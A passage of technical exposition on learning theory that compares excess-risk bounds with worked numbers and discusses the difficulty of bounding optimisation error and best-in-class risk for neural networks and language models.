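If the loss is never negative, the best-in-class risk is at least 0, so the excess risk is at most R(f), which is at most R̂(f) + g. The inequality above improves on this trivial bound only if the lowest training loss in the class is larger than the Hoeffding term. Suppose that the training loss of f is 0.30, g is 0.05 and the Hoeffding term is 0.01. The trivial bound is then 0.35. If the lowest training loss in the class is 0.28, the inequality gives 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. If it is 0, the inequality gives 0.36.

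For image classifiers that can fit random labels, the lowest training loss is about 0, so the optimisation error is about equal to the training loss and the inequality adds nothing. For a language model, the lowest training loss is probably well above 0, since the weights cannot store the whole training text, but nobody knows its value. If a second training run reaches a lower loss, the optimisation error of the first was at least the difference. But without a certificate of the kind available for linear filters, no number of runs gives an upper limit on the optimisation error below the training loss itself.

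The best-in-class risk is equally hard to find. The test error of any network in the class gives an upper limit. For a class that can fit far more than n² examples, the impossibility result of Müller and colleagues rules out a useful lower limit valid for all distributions. We then know only that the best-in-class risk lies between 0 and the lowest risk anyone has found.

To show that a trained network beats every model in a smaller class, we need neither quantity, only an upper limit on its risk that lies below a lower limit on theirs. Bazinet and colleagues' bound of 17.36 per cent for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 can serve as the upper limit. If every model in some smaller class gets at least 18 per cent of the 50,000 training images wrong, the network beats all of them, subject to the failure probabilities of the two limits.
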